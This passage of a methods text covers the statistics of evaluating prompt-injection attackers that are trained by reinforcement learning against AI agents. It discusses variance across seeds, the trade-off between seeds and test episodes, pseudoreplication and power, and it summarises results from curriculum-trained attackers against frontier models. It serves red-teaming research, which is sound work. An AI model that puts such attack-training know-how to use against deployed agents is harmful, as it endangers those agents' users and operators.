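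Small experiments give a misleading picture of such a recipe. Suppose a team trains three attackers with q = 0.3 and a = 0.6 and measures each one perfectly. The possible results are:

| Runs that take off | Probability | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 34% | 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 44% | 20% |
| 2 of 3 | 19% | 40% |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 60% |

In 37% of these experiments, all three runs end the same way, so the team measures no spread between seeds even though the true spread, τ, is 27 points. If two teams each train three attackers with this recipe, their averages differ by at least 20 points about 65% of the time.

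The model is crude, because real runs can also improve slowly or collapse after a good start, so their results may be less neatly divided. It still shows why a standard deviation alone is a poor summary when runs sometimes fail. A τ of 27 points could mean that all runs are scattered around a middling result, or that most fail and a few do very well. A list of the individual results would distinguish these two cases.

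### Climbing from easier targets to harder ones

*Climbing the Hill* tests what happens when an attacker starts with no successes. The final targets are two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, which is harder to attack. The attacker has about 4 billion parameters and trains with the *PISmith* method, either directly against the final target or through a curriculum that starts with easier targets and moves to harder ones. Each stage of the curriculum starts with the attacker from the previous stage and changes only the target.

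The tasks come from AgentDyn, a benchmark in which AI agents handle shopping, GitHub and daily-life requests. Each attacker trained on the 180 GitHub cases, then made ten attempts at each of the 560 cases in the full test, for 5,600 episodes per target. The test therefore includes the training cases, although the GitHub results also appear separately.

| Training targets, in order | Final target | ASR on final target |
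|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% |

The zeros are exact, because a single success would have raised the share of cases with at least one success to 0.2%, and that share is also 0.0%. RL-Hammer, an earlier method that trains against an undefended model and the final target at the same time, also had no successes against either target.

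Training on an easier target helps only if what the attacker learns also works on the next target. GPT-4o-mini was easy to attack, but what the attacker learned from it hardly worked on Luna. Before the Terra stage, the researchers froze two attackers and gave each ten attempts at each of the 180 training cases. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 attempts. The one that had also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of its attempts, and further training raised its success rate on the same cases to 29.2%.

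The 1.9% success rate amounts to about 34 successes, but they were clustered in only 11 of the 180 cases. If every case had been equally hard, about 17% of the groups of ten attempts would have contained a success, but only 6% did. The attacker's success rate still rose sharply from that starting point.

The attacker with no successes in 1,800 attempts later succeeded about 20 times in 1,800 attempts at the same cases, after its Terra stage, so its success rate can't have stayed at zero throughout training. Either the run found a few successes, or the bonus for variety changed the attacker enough to make some possible. *Climbing the Hill* acknowledges that zero successes in 1,800 attempts shows only that the rate was too low to be useful for training, not that it was zero.

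### What a failed run says about its recipe

The paper doesn't state the number of training runs per arm, the seeds, the group size or the number of training attempts. It reports a single result for each arm, with no spread, so readers have to assume one run per arm. Cost is a likely reason for this, since the researchers report that they couldn't afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family.

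The single run of direct training supports two claims of very different strength. The first is that the attacker it produced almost never succeeds. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 5,600 attempts puts its true ASR on these 560 cases below about 0.05%. For cases in general, it is safer to divide by the number of cases, which gives a limit of about 0.5%.

The second claim is about the recipe, for which the sample size is one run. If each run succeeds with probability q, a single failure only rules out a q above 95% at the usual confidence level, because a recipe with a q of 95% would still fail 5% of the time. Treating the direct runs against Luna and Terra as two trials of the same experiment would lower that limit to 78%. Three failed runs against one target would lower it to 63%, and ten would lower it to 26%. Showing that fewer than one run in twenty succeeds would take 59 failed runs.

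The many test episodes don't narrow this down. Suppose the starting attacker's success rate was also below 0.05%. At 0.05%, a run with 15,000 training attempts would average seven or eight successes, so almost every run would have something to learn from. At one in a million, only 1.5% of runs would have any successes. A test with no successes in 5,600 attempts is compatible with both rates.

However, a q near 95% for direct training is unlikely given the rest of the study. The researchers used *PISmith* in seven stages against frontier models, including a later one against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. Three stages took off, and all three began with an attacker that an earlier stage had prepared well. The other four started from the untrained model or from an attacker whose skills didn't carry over, and all four ended below 1%. If preparation made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance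 that the three stages that took off were exactly the three with well-prepared attackers.

That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The stages had different targets, some built on the same earlier runs, and preparation was classified as good or bad only after the results were known. The measured starting success rates support the explanation better. The attacker that improved sharply against Terra started at 1.9%, and the one that improved sharply against Muse-Spark-1.2 started at 14.2%, while the one that failed against Terra had no successes in 1,800 attempts. This is good evidence that a nonzero starting rate helps a run improve, but it isn't enough to estimate how often direct training would fail, or how much the 18.3% against Terra would change with another seed.

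### Measured differences between seeds

Researchers saw runs fail completely long before they trained language models to attack each other. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger trained simulated robots from camera images, with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. They chose these tasks because earlier results on them varied a lot. On a walking task, several runs hadn't improved after 500 practice episodes, and most of those didn't improve in the next 500 either. The other runs had fairly similar results.

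On that task, the average score over ten seeds was 769 out of a possible 1,000, with a standard deviation of 350. The take-off model reproduces both numbers if 83% of runs reach about 930 and the others stay at zero.

Bjorck and colleagues traced the failed runs to the network that chose the robot's movements. Its outputs grew so large that they got stuck at their limits, where the learning signal nearly vanished. Changes that prevented this and related problems cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. The researchers also trained pairs of runs with the same initial weights and the same first experiences but different randomness afterwards. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so a lack of early successes didn't explain the failures. A mixture of good and failed runs can therefore have more than one cause.

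Newer work with language models shows that runs with different seeds can agree closely on one measure and differ widely on another. In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models with three seeds each, using both GRPO and a variant that encourages shorter answers. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Averaging over five benchmarks probably reduced it, because variations on individual benchmarks partly cancel out. The starting models could also already solve many of the problems, so training didn't have to wait for a first success. Answer length varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12% to 17% of the average.

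*Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports larger differences between runs that trained a voice assistant to reason while the user is still speaking. Over three GRPO runs, the standard deviation was 5 points for overall accuracy, 6 for questions that require several searches, and 12 for multiple-choice questions. Some of this is test noise, which could have a standard deviation of about 3 points for overall accuracy with 200 test tasks. Because variances add, that would still leave a standard deviation of about 4 points from training. Sparse rewards can't be the main cause here either, because training began from a model that already scored 72%. The best run reached 80% and the average of the three was 73%, so a team that ran only the best seed would have reported a gain of eight points instead of one.

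The table adds the measurements from *WinDOM*, the Greek reasoning experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, and *Divide and Inject*.

| Source | What varied between seeds | Seeds | Standard deviation | Attack experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorck and colleagues | Robot control by reinforcement learning | 10 | 76 to 350 on a scale of 1,000 | No |
| *QLPO* | Reasoning by reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.4 to 0.7 points | No |
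| *WinDOM* | Screen clicking by reinforcement learning | 3 | Best and worst at most 0.9 points apart | No |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek reasoning by imitation | 3 | 4.4 points | No |
| Li and Shi | Voice assistant by reinforcement learning | 3 | 5 to 12 points | No |
| *Divide and Inject* | Search for prompt injections | 3 | 0.7 to 5.8 points | Yes, but without training an attacker |

None of these rows gives the spread for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which is the number a team would need. The language-model figures are also rough, because three runs are too few to estimate a spread well. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for a standard deviation from three runs goes from about half the measured value to more than six times it. With a measured 0.7 points, the true value could be as high as 4.4, and with a measured 5 it could be anywhere from 2.6 to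 31. If some runs never start learning, the results don't follow a bell curve and even this interval is too narrow.

The starting success rate is a better guide to which figure applies. If an untrained attacker already succeeds in a few percent of its attempts on many different tasks, a run has hundreds of successes to learn from, and a τ of a few points is a reasonable first guess. If a run is likely to produce only one or two successes in its whole training budget, some runs will probably never learn to attack successfully, and τ could be close to half the ASR of the runs that do. If those successful runs reach 60%, τ would be about 30 points, six times the spread in the running example.

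## Dividing a budget between seeds and episodes

An arm's average ASR can be too high or too low because training happened to produce unusually strong or weak attackers, or because those attackers were lucky or unlucky in testing. Adding seeds reduces both errors, while adding episodes per seed reduces only the testing error but usually takes much less compute. A team can work out the best mix from the size of each error and the compute needed for each seed and each episode.

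### The two parts of the error

Suppose an arm has S seeds and each seed's attacker runs n test episodes. The team measures one success rate per attacker and averages the S rates.

Attacker i has its own true ASR, pᵢ, which differs from the arm's average p. These differences have a variance of τ². The test then measures pᵢ with a binomial error, whose variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Over all the attackers the recipe could produce, pᵢ averages p and pᵢ² averages p² + τ², so pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) averages p(1 − p) − τ². Adding the two variances and dividing by S, because the attackers are independent, gives

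variance of the arm's mean = τ²/S + (p(1 − p) − τ²)/(Sn)

The seed term, τ²/S, is the variance due to randomness in training the attackers. The episode term, (p(1 − p) − τ²)/(Sn), is the variance due to randomness in their test episodes. The number of episodes per seed, n, appears only in the episode term, so running more episodes per seed cannot bring the total variance below τ²/S.

For arm A of the running example, with an average ASR of 5% and a τ of 5 points, the standard errors in percentage points are:

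| Episodes per seed | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.74 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| Unlimited | 2.24 | 1.58 |

Ten seeds with 100 episodes each, or 1,000 episodes in total, give a more precise average than five seeds with 50,000 episodes in total.

Mahmud and colleagues derived this formula for tasks and repeated attempts; here attackers take the place of tasks. Their appendix also explains why the mean over attackers is unbiased however short the test is. A hundred episodes give an imprecise estimate for a single attacker, but the error is zero on average.

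The formula assumes that an attacker's episodes are independent once its true ASR is fixed. If the attacker makes ten attempts per task and the within-task correlation is 0.3, the episode term is multiplied by the task design effect, 3.7. In most experiments, every attacker is also tested on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every measured rate, and adding seeds doesn't reduce this error. Testing both arms on the same tasks removes most of it from the difference between them.

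### How much one seed is worth

Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients. The hospital corresponds to the seed and the patient to the episode. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, review the standard tools for it, starting with the intraclass correlation. It works for seeds as it does for tasks, with the variance between attackers in place of the variance between tasks:

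ρ = τ²/(p(1 − p))

In arm A, ρ is 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.053. Even a value this small has a noticeable effect. Before testing, an attacker from arm A has a 5% chance of succeeding in its first episode. If it succeeds, its chance of succeeding in the next one rises to 10%, because the first success suggests that it is one of the stronger attackers.

Replacing τ² with ρp(1 − p) in the variance formula gives

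variance of the arm's mean = p(1 − p)/(Sn) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance we would get from Sn independent episodes. The part inside is the design effect, here for repeated episodes on the same seed. A seed with n episodes therefore counts as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent episodes. For arm A, this is 6.8 with ten episodes, 16.1 with 100 and 18.7 with 1,000. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so a seed in arm A never counts as more than 19 independent episodes. In arm B, where the ASR is 10% and τ is also 5 points, the limit is 36.

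Ignoring the design effect makes results look far too precise. With five seeds from arm A and 10,000 episodes per seed, the true standard error is 2.24 points, but treating the 50,000 episodes as independent gives 0.10 points.

A cluster can provide only a limited amount of information, which also limits a study's power. *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units* (2022), a trial protocol, gives a simple version of the calculation. With individual assignment, the trial would have needed 139 participants per arm. At an intraclass correlation of 0.03, an intensive care unit provides at most as much information as 33 independent participants, so each arm needs at least 139 × 0.03 = 4.2 units, which rounds up to five, even if each unit could recruit without limit. With eight units per arm, a rough calculation put the number needed at only 47 participants per unit.

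A trial with too few clusters can't reach its target power, however many participants each cluster has. With five clusters per arm and a difference of half a standard deviation, a trial can't reach 80% power at any cluster size if the correlation within clusters is above 0.079 (*A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, 2005). Even 100 clusters per arm are far too few when the difference is 0.05 standard deviations and the correlation exceeds about 0.02 (*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, 2011). At an ASR of 5%, a difference of that size is about one percentage point.

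Rutterford and colleagues recommend planning with the intraclass correlation, ρ, for binary outcomes unless the proportion is very small, as it often is for attacks. The alternative is the coefficient of variation, k = τ/p, which is the spread in success rates across seeds divided by their average. When successes are rare, ρ is close to k²p, so the limit of 1/ρ independent episodes per seed contains about 1/k² successes. In arm A, k is 1, so each seed is worth only about one independent success, however many times its attacker succeeds in testing.

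The coefficient of variation also suits runs that either succeed or stay near zero, because k then depends only on the fraction that succeed. A recipe that makes the successful attackers twice as strong also doubles τ, so assuming the same τ in both arms would understate the error in the better arm.

### The best number of episodes per seed

Let C be the cost of one training run and c the cost of one test episode. A seed with n episodes costs C + cn, so a budget of B per arm pays for S = B/(C + cn) seeds. Writing w for p(1 − p) − τ² and substituting this S into the variance formula gives

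variance of the arm's mean = (C + cn)(τ² + w/n)/B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two parts that depend on n. One is cnτ², which grows with n because money spent on testing can't pay for more seeds. The other is Cw/n, which shrinks as testing becomes more precise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so n² = Cw/(cτ²). Since w/τ² is the same as (1 − ρ)/ρ, the best number of episodes per seed is

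n* = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

The best number of episodes per attacker does not depend on the budget B, so a team whose budget doubles should train twice as many attackers and test each one on the same number of episodes as before.

The ratio C/c is the price of a training run measured in episodes. The table gives n* for several ratios, rounded to two figures.

| Intraclass correlation ρ | C/c = 100 | C/c = 1,000 | C/c = 10,000 |
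|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 320 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 310 | 990 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 140 | 440 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 63 | 200 |

The best number of episodes, n*, grows with the square root of the budget used by each training run, so a hundredfold increase in that amount raises n* only tenfold. If a training run uses as much of the budget as 15,000 episodes, the number of training attempts in *PISmith*, then n* is about 520 with the values of arm A.

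At the other extreme, if a new unit requires nothing beyond its own test, as with a new test task, the formula gives zero episodes per unit, which in practice means one. An attacker that takes thousands of attempts to train warrants more test episodes.

### Sixty thousand units

Suppose a team has a budget equivalent to 60,000 episodes for each arm. A training run uses the equivalent of 5,000, the average ASR is 4%, and τ is 2 points. Then τ² is 0.0004, w is 0.0384 − 0.0004 = 0.038, and ρ is about 0.0104, so the episodes from one seed never give more information than 96 independent episodes. Each row below uses almost the whole budget, and all errors are in percentage points.

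| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Cost of training | Error from seeds | Error from episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55,000 | 5,000 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| 11 | about 450 | 55,000 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

(The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For ten seeds, the variance is 0.0004/10 + 0.038/10,000 = 0.0000438, and its square root is 0.66 points.)

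With three seeds and 15,000 episodes per seed, almost all of the remaining error comes from having only three attackers. The team would need about three times the budget to match the precision of ten seeds while still running 15,000 episodes per seed. Training a twelfth seed would leave no money for testing.

The formula gives an n* of 689, which lies between the last two rows. If a team could train 10.5 attackers, this n* would give a standard error of 0.657 points. Both whole-number designs have standard errors within about 1% of that.

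Moderate departures from the optimum generally lose little efficiency. *Optimal design of cluster randomized crossover trials with a continuous outcome* (2024) defines relative efficiency as the variance of the best design divided by the variance of the design in question, and counts a design as highly efficient at 0.95 or above. Ignoring the rounding of seeds to whole numbers, any design with about 350 to 1,370 episodes per seed is highly efficient here. A design with six seeds and 5,000 episodes per seed has a relative efficiency of 0.64, so it would need a 57% larger budget to match the best design.

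This flatness helps because nobody knows τ in advance. Suppose the team plans for a τ of 2 points and tests each attacker on 690 episodes. If τ is really 4 points, the team needs a budget only 3% larger than it would with the ideal number of episodes to reach the same precision. If τ is really 1 point, it needs a budget 9% larger. A wrong guess affects the forecast of the standard error much more. With a τ of 4 points, the standard error is about 1.25 points instead of the forecast 0.66. A rough guess at τ is therefore good enough for dividing a budget, but not for deciding whether the budget is large enough.

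A cautious team can plan for the worst plausible case. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (2026) uses the largest plausible values for the variances and the intraclass correlation to plan medical trials in which only one arm treats patients in groups. For attackers, the team would use the largest plausible τ, which leads to slightly shorter tests and a less optimistic forecast.

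The two arms needn't receive equal shares either. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, show that the number of clusters in each arm should be proportional to its between-cluster standard deviation, and the total number of individuals to its within-cluster standard deviation. In one of their examples, the correlation within schools is 0.1 in the control arm and 0.01 in the treatment arm, with equal total variance, and the best design puts only 24% of the schools in the treatment arm. In an attack experiment, a plain recipe whose runs nearly all end close to zero needs fewer seeds than a new one whose runs sometimes end well above zero. But the gain is modest. If τ is twice as large in one arm as in the other and testing error is negligible, an equal split needs only 11% more seeds in total than the best split. Without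 good evidence about both spreads, equal numbers are a sensible choice.

### Measurements from simulated robots

Bjorck and colleagues made an early measurement of the two terms in their 2021 experiments with simulated robots. In their appendix, they derive the same decomposition for scores of any kind and estimate both variances from ten training runs with ten test episodes each. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

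| Task | Variance between runs | Variance within runs | Share between runs | Fall in standard error from 10 to 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 80,003 | 1,922 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Hopping | 9,774 | 451 | 96% | 0.2% |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 5,711 | 11,183 | 34% | 8% |
| Turning an object with a finger | 55,216 | 143,763 | 28% | 10% |
| Reaching for a target | 35,232 | 176,212 | 17% | 16% |

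On the reaching task, episodes within a run vary five times as much as runs vary from one another. Even there, running ten times as many episodes would reduce the standard error by only 16%, while doubling the number of seeds would reduce it by 29%. Bjorck and colleagues concluded that longer tests would bring only minor gains on these five tasks, but might help more on others.

The between-run figures may be somewhat too high. The variance of ten-episode averages includes a tenth of the within-run variance, and the appendix doesn't state whether the researchers subtracted it. If they didn't, the reduction on the reaching task would be 26%, which is still less than the gain from doubling the seeds.

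The shares can't be used as the ρ of an attack experiment, because these tasks were picked for their large spread and their scores were graded instead of recording success or failure. When an attacker rarely succeeds, the outcome of a single episode is mostly chance, which lowers ρ. Newer measurements of the spread between language-model runs usually give a single standard deviation that includes testing error, so a team has to subtract that error before using the figure for τ.

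### When more episodes help

The two terms are equal when each seed has (1 − ρ)/ρ episodes, which is 18 in arm A and 95 in the budget example. Longer tests are worthwhile near or below this number. With ten seeds in the budget example, going from 95 to 1,000 episodes per seed cuts the standard error from 0.89 to 0.66 points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts it only to 0.64.

Testing each seed for more episodes also helps when training runs end very close together. If τ in the budget example were 0.2 points instead of 2, n* would be about 6,900. Six seeds with 5,000 episodes each would then do best, with a standard error of 0.14 points, followed by three seeds with 15,000 (0.15), ten with 1,000 (0.21) and eleven with 450 (0.28). But three runs with similar results are weak evidence that τ is that small, especially when a few runs may fail to learn. If a team uses six seeds because it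 expects a τ of 0.2 points, and τ is really 2, its standard error is 0.82 points instead of the 0.66 it would have had with ten seeds. The opposite mistake gives 0.21 points instead of 0.14.

The best number of episodes per seed also rises when success is very rare. If the average ASR is 0.1% instead of 4%, and τ is still half the average, it rises from about 690 to about 4,500. With only 450 episodes per seed, nearly two-thirds of the attackers would have no successes, and the team could hardly tell a weak attacker from a slightly better one.

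Graded scores can be noisy too. In *IMP-MARL*, Leroy, Morato and colleagues (2023) trained teams of software agents to schedule inspections and repairs, for example at offshore wind farms. They then repeated the same test several times on the networks from one training run. With 100 episodes per test, the average scores differed by up to 232 units, at a point where the best average was about −2,790. The largest difference fell to 100 units with 1,000 episodes and 25 with 10,000. They settled on ten seeds and 10,000 episodes for each saved version of the networks.

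These repeated tests came from only one of 1,920 training runs, and Leroy and colleagues say the tests support no final conclusion. They also measure only the testing error. Without an estimate of τ, they can't show that 10,000 episodes were a better use of the budget than more seeds. The researchers had another reason to test precisely, because they represented each seed by the best-scoring of its roughly 100 saved versions, and a noisy test can rank the wrong version first.

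Finally, a team may have some money left, but not enough for another training run. If it has trained ten attackers and can afford only another 3,000 episodes, it may as well run them. In the budget example, the extra episodes would lower the standard error from 0.66 to about 0.65 points.

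## How many seeds are needed to separate two arms

Once the number of episodes per attacker is fixed, the chance of separating two arms depends mostly on how many attackers a team trains. It also depends on the statistical test, because the wrong one can treat five training runs as thousands of independent observations.

### Pooling the episodes

The common mistake is pseudoreplication, in which a team pools all the episodes in each arm and compares the two shares as if the episodes were independent. This ignores the design effect, so the test understates the standard error by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

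Suppose a team unknowingly compares two copies of arm A from the running example, which has an average ASR of 5% and a τ of 5 points. In the pooled test, a difference counts as significant when the gap exceeds 1.96 times the calculated standard error. Dividing 1.96 by the square root of the design effect gives the threshold in true standard errors, and the normal distribution then gives the false positive rate.

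| Episodes per seed | Design effect | Standard error too small by a factor of | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 54 | 7.3 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 527 | 23 | 93% |

With five seeds per arm and 1,000 episodes per seed, the pooled test gives a standard error of 0.44 points for the difference between arms, but the true standard error is 3.2 points. Any difference above about 0.85 points therefore counts as significant, and chance alone produces a difference that large in about four out of five experiments.

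Training more seeds doesn't repair the test. The calculated and the true standard error both shrink with the number of seeds, so their ratio stays the same, and so does the false positive rate. (The figures are approximate when there are very few seeds, because the attackers' success rates don't follow a bell curve.)

With the same five seeds and 1,000 episodes, the pooled test finds arm B significantly better than arm A in about 89% of experiments, and finds arm A, the worse one, significantly better in another 3%. A significant result is very weak evidence of a real difference, though, because the test also finds a difference between identical arms 79% of the time.

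### Tests that use one number per seed

The simplest valid approach is to calculate one success rate for each attacker and compare the two lists of rates. Welch's t-test does this with

t = (x̄_B − x̄_A)/√(s_A²/S + s_B²/S)

where x̄ is an arm's average over its S seeds and s is the standard deviation of its S rates. The team doesn't need to know τ or correct for testing error, because the measured rates already vary for both reasons. Unlike the original t-test, Welch's version doesn't assume that the two arms have equal spreads, which suits a comparison between a plain recipe that nearly always fails and a new one that sometimes works.

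A few seeds give a poor estimate of the spread, so a t-test with fewer seeds has a higher threshold for t. If both arms have equal spreads, the threshold at the 5% level is 2.78 with three seeds per arm, 2.31 with five and 2.10 with ten. If nearly all the spread comes from one arm, the threshold rises to 4.30 with three seeds per arm and 2.78 with five.

Welch's test assumes that seeds are independent and that rates roughly follow a bell curve. The second assumption matters less as the number of seeds grows, but it can matter a lot with three. Suppose every attacker from one arm ends at 5%, while attackers from the other end at 0 or 10% with equal probability, so the true averages are equal. A quarter of the time, all three runs in the second arm end at the same rate. The measured spread is then close to zero in both arms, and the test falsely indicates a difference in averages. With five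 seeds, this happens about 6% of the time.

A permutation test doesn't assume that results are normally distributed. If the two recipes are equivalent, the arm labels are arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the same attackers into two groups was equally likely. The test computes the gap for every division, and the p-value is the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

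With three seeds per arm, a permutation test has only 20 ways to divide the six attackers into two groups of three. Even if every attacker from arm B beats every attacker from arm A, the observed division and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Three seeds per arm therefore can't produce a result that is significant at the 5% level in this test.

| Seeds in the two arms | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
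|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.057 |
| 3 and 5 | 56 | 0.036 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

(For unequal arms, the table doubles the one-sided value.)

The same floor applies to tests based on ranks, such as the Mann-Whitney test. With four seeds per arm, only a complete separation of the two arms is significant at the 5% level, because the next most extreme result has a p-value of 0.057. A team with enough compute for only three runs of the more demanding recipe can still get a p-value below 5% by training five attackers with the other recipe.

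A t-test on three seeds can give a p-value much smaller than 0.10, but only because it assumes the results are normally distributed, and three seeds are far too few to check that assumption.

The permutation test checks whether the two recipes produce the same distribution of attackers, so it can reject that hypothesis when only the spreads differ. In the example above, with five seeds per arm, it also rejects about 6% of the time. A team that reported such a rejection as a difference in average ASR would be wrong, because the recipes differ only in spread.

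The third approach is a statistical model of the individual episodes in which each seed has its own success rate. In a beta-binomial model, attacker i succeeds xᵢ times in nᵢ episodes, and

xᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ), with pᵢ ~ Beta(mean p_arm, correlation ρ)

The model estimates the two arm averages and the correlation together. A mixed model, also called a random-effects model, is similar but gives each seed a random shift on the log-odds scale. Both can handle attackers tested on different numbers of episodes. A mixed model can also include a random shift for each task, so that its conclusions extend to new tasks as well as new seeds.

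These models use the data more fully, but they work badly with few seeds. They must estimate the spread between seeds from those few runs, and the usual fitting method tends to underestimate it. The standard tests then treat that estimate as nearly exact and produce too many false positives. If the runs within each arm happen to end close together, the estimated spread can be zero, which makes the model equivalent to the pooled test. With fewer than about ten seeds per arm, Welch's test is the safer main analysis, with each run's rate reported beside it so readers can see whether a few failed runs account for the result.

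### The bootstrap with five seeds

Many papers report bootstrap intervals instead of using any of these tests. A bootstrap interval is the middle 95% of the averages obtained by repeatedly resampling the seeds' measured rates. The bootstrap is popular because it assumes no particular distribution.

In 2018, Colas and colleagues measured how often the bootstrap and Welch's test give false positives with few seeds. They trained one algorithm 42 times on a simulated running task, repeatedly drew two random groups from these runs, and counted how often each test found a difference between the groups. All the runs came from the same algorithm, so any difference a test found was a false positive. With five seeds per group, the false positive rate was about 10% for the bootstrap and slightly more than 5% for Welch's test. Colas and colleagues suspected that Welch's test exceeded 5% because the scores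 seemed to form two clusters.

They recommended Welch's test over the bootstrap, a significance threshold below 5%, and at least 20 seeds when using the bootstrap. The exact percentages are uncertain because the measurement covers one algorithm on one task, and all the random groups were drawn from the same 42 runs.

A calculation for normally distributed data gives much the same answer and identifies two causes. The bootstrap treats the measured runs as the whole population, which shrinks the estimated spread by a factor of √((S − 1)/S), where S is the number of seeds per arm. It also ignores the uncertainty in that estimate, so with five seeds per arm it in effect uses a threshold of 1.96 where the t-test uses 2.31. Together, these errors give a false positive rate of about 18% with three seeds per arm, 12% with five, 8% with ten and 6% with twenty.

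The two tests can disagree on real data. Colas and colleagues also compared two variants of their algorithm that explore in different ways. With five seeds each, the bootstrap interval excluded zero while Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. In a new comparison with ten seeds each, both tests found a difference, and Welch's p-value was 0.0037. The bootstrap was right the first time, but that doesn't show it is more reliable, because a test that rejects too easily will often be right when a difference exists.

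### Seeds for 80% power

The number of seeds depends on the gap between the arms relative to the spread within them. If d is the true gap divided by the between-seed standard deviation, the same reasoning as for two attackers gives

S = 2 × 7.85/d² = 15.7/d²

The t-test's higher threshold adds about one seed per arm. The table gives the results for a two-sided test at the 5% level, along with the power of smaller experiments. It assumes equal spreads and enough episodes that testing error is negligible.

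| Gap in between-seed standard deviations | Seeds per arm for 80% power | Power with 3 seeds | Power with 5 seeds | Power with 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| 1 | 17 | 16% | 29% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 9 | 29% | 55% | 89% |
| 2 | 6 | 46% | 79% | 99% |

Language-model research commonly uses three seeds per arm, which gives an experiment less than a 50% chance of detecting a gap of two standard deviations between the arms. An experiment with five seeds per arm usually detects a gap that large, but it misses a gap of one standard deviation seven times out of ten.

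In the running example, the gap and τ are both 5 points, so d is exactly 1 and the table gives 17 seeds. Testing error adds a little to the spread of the measured rates:

| Episodes per seed | Seeds per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59 |
| 100 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 17 |

So the team needs about 18 attackers per arm, each tested on 1,000 episodes. Training them at the scale of *PISmith* takes 270,000 attempts per arm. Using ten times as many test episodes per attacker would reduce the number of seeds needed per arm by only one.

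With five seeds per arm and 1,000 episodes per seed, the power is about 28%. The true gap is 5 points, but if the measured spread is close to the true one, the observed gap has to exceed about 7.4 points to be significant. Experiments that find a significant difference will therefore mostly exaggerate it, and a team that plans its own experiment around the published gap will train too few seeds.

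The answer of 18 depends heavily on the guess for τ, because the number of seeds grows with the square of τ. With 1,000 episodes per seed, the team would need five seeds per arm if τ were 2 points and about 65 if it were 10.

### When runs take off or fail

The calculation so far assumes that success rates vary smoothly around an average. If runs either reach a high success rate or stay near zero, most of the information from a seed is which outcome occurred, so the team can count each seed as one success or failure.

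Suppose 30% of runs take off under one recipe and 70% under another. The formula for comparing two proportions, with seeds in place of episodes, gives about 24 seeds per arm, and Fisher's exact test needs about 28. If the rates are 30% and 50%, the formula gives about 93 seeds per arm, and the exact test needs more. Few teams could train language-model attackers on that many seeds.

With five seeds per arm, Fisher's test finds a significant difference only if one arm has at least four more take-offs than the other, such as five against one or four against none. Three against none gives a p-value of 0.17. If the true take-off rates are 30% and 70%, the arm with the higher rate does significantly better in only 15% of experiments.

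Welch's test does no better here. If all successful runs reach the same ASR and all failed runs stay at zero, it rejects in the same cases as Fisher's test with five seeds. When each run in both arms has a 30% chance of succeeding, its false positive rate is only about 1%. So the same test can be too strict or too lenient with few seeds, depending on whether one arm or both have runs that fail.

Counting take-offs ignores how strong the successful attackers are. Two recipes that take off equally often look the same even if one reaches 60% ASR and the other 30%. A team can report both the share of runs that took off and the average ASR among those runs, but it should base its main comparison on the average ASR over all runs. If it compared only the runs that took off, a recipe that rarely works could look best because of one good run.

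The team also has to define take-off before it sees the results, for example as an ASR above 5% on the validation tasks. If it picks the cutoff afterwards, it can usually find one that favours either arm.

A run that finishes normally but learns nothing is a result of the recipe, so it stays in the comparison. Animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform very badly because they know of genes that cause this in certain mazes, but Patterson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no comparable knowledge to justify removing a bad run. A crash caused by a full disk, however, is a reason to repeat the run with the same seed.

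### Five seeds in a jailbreaking study

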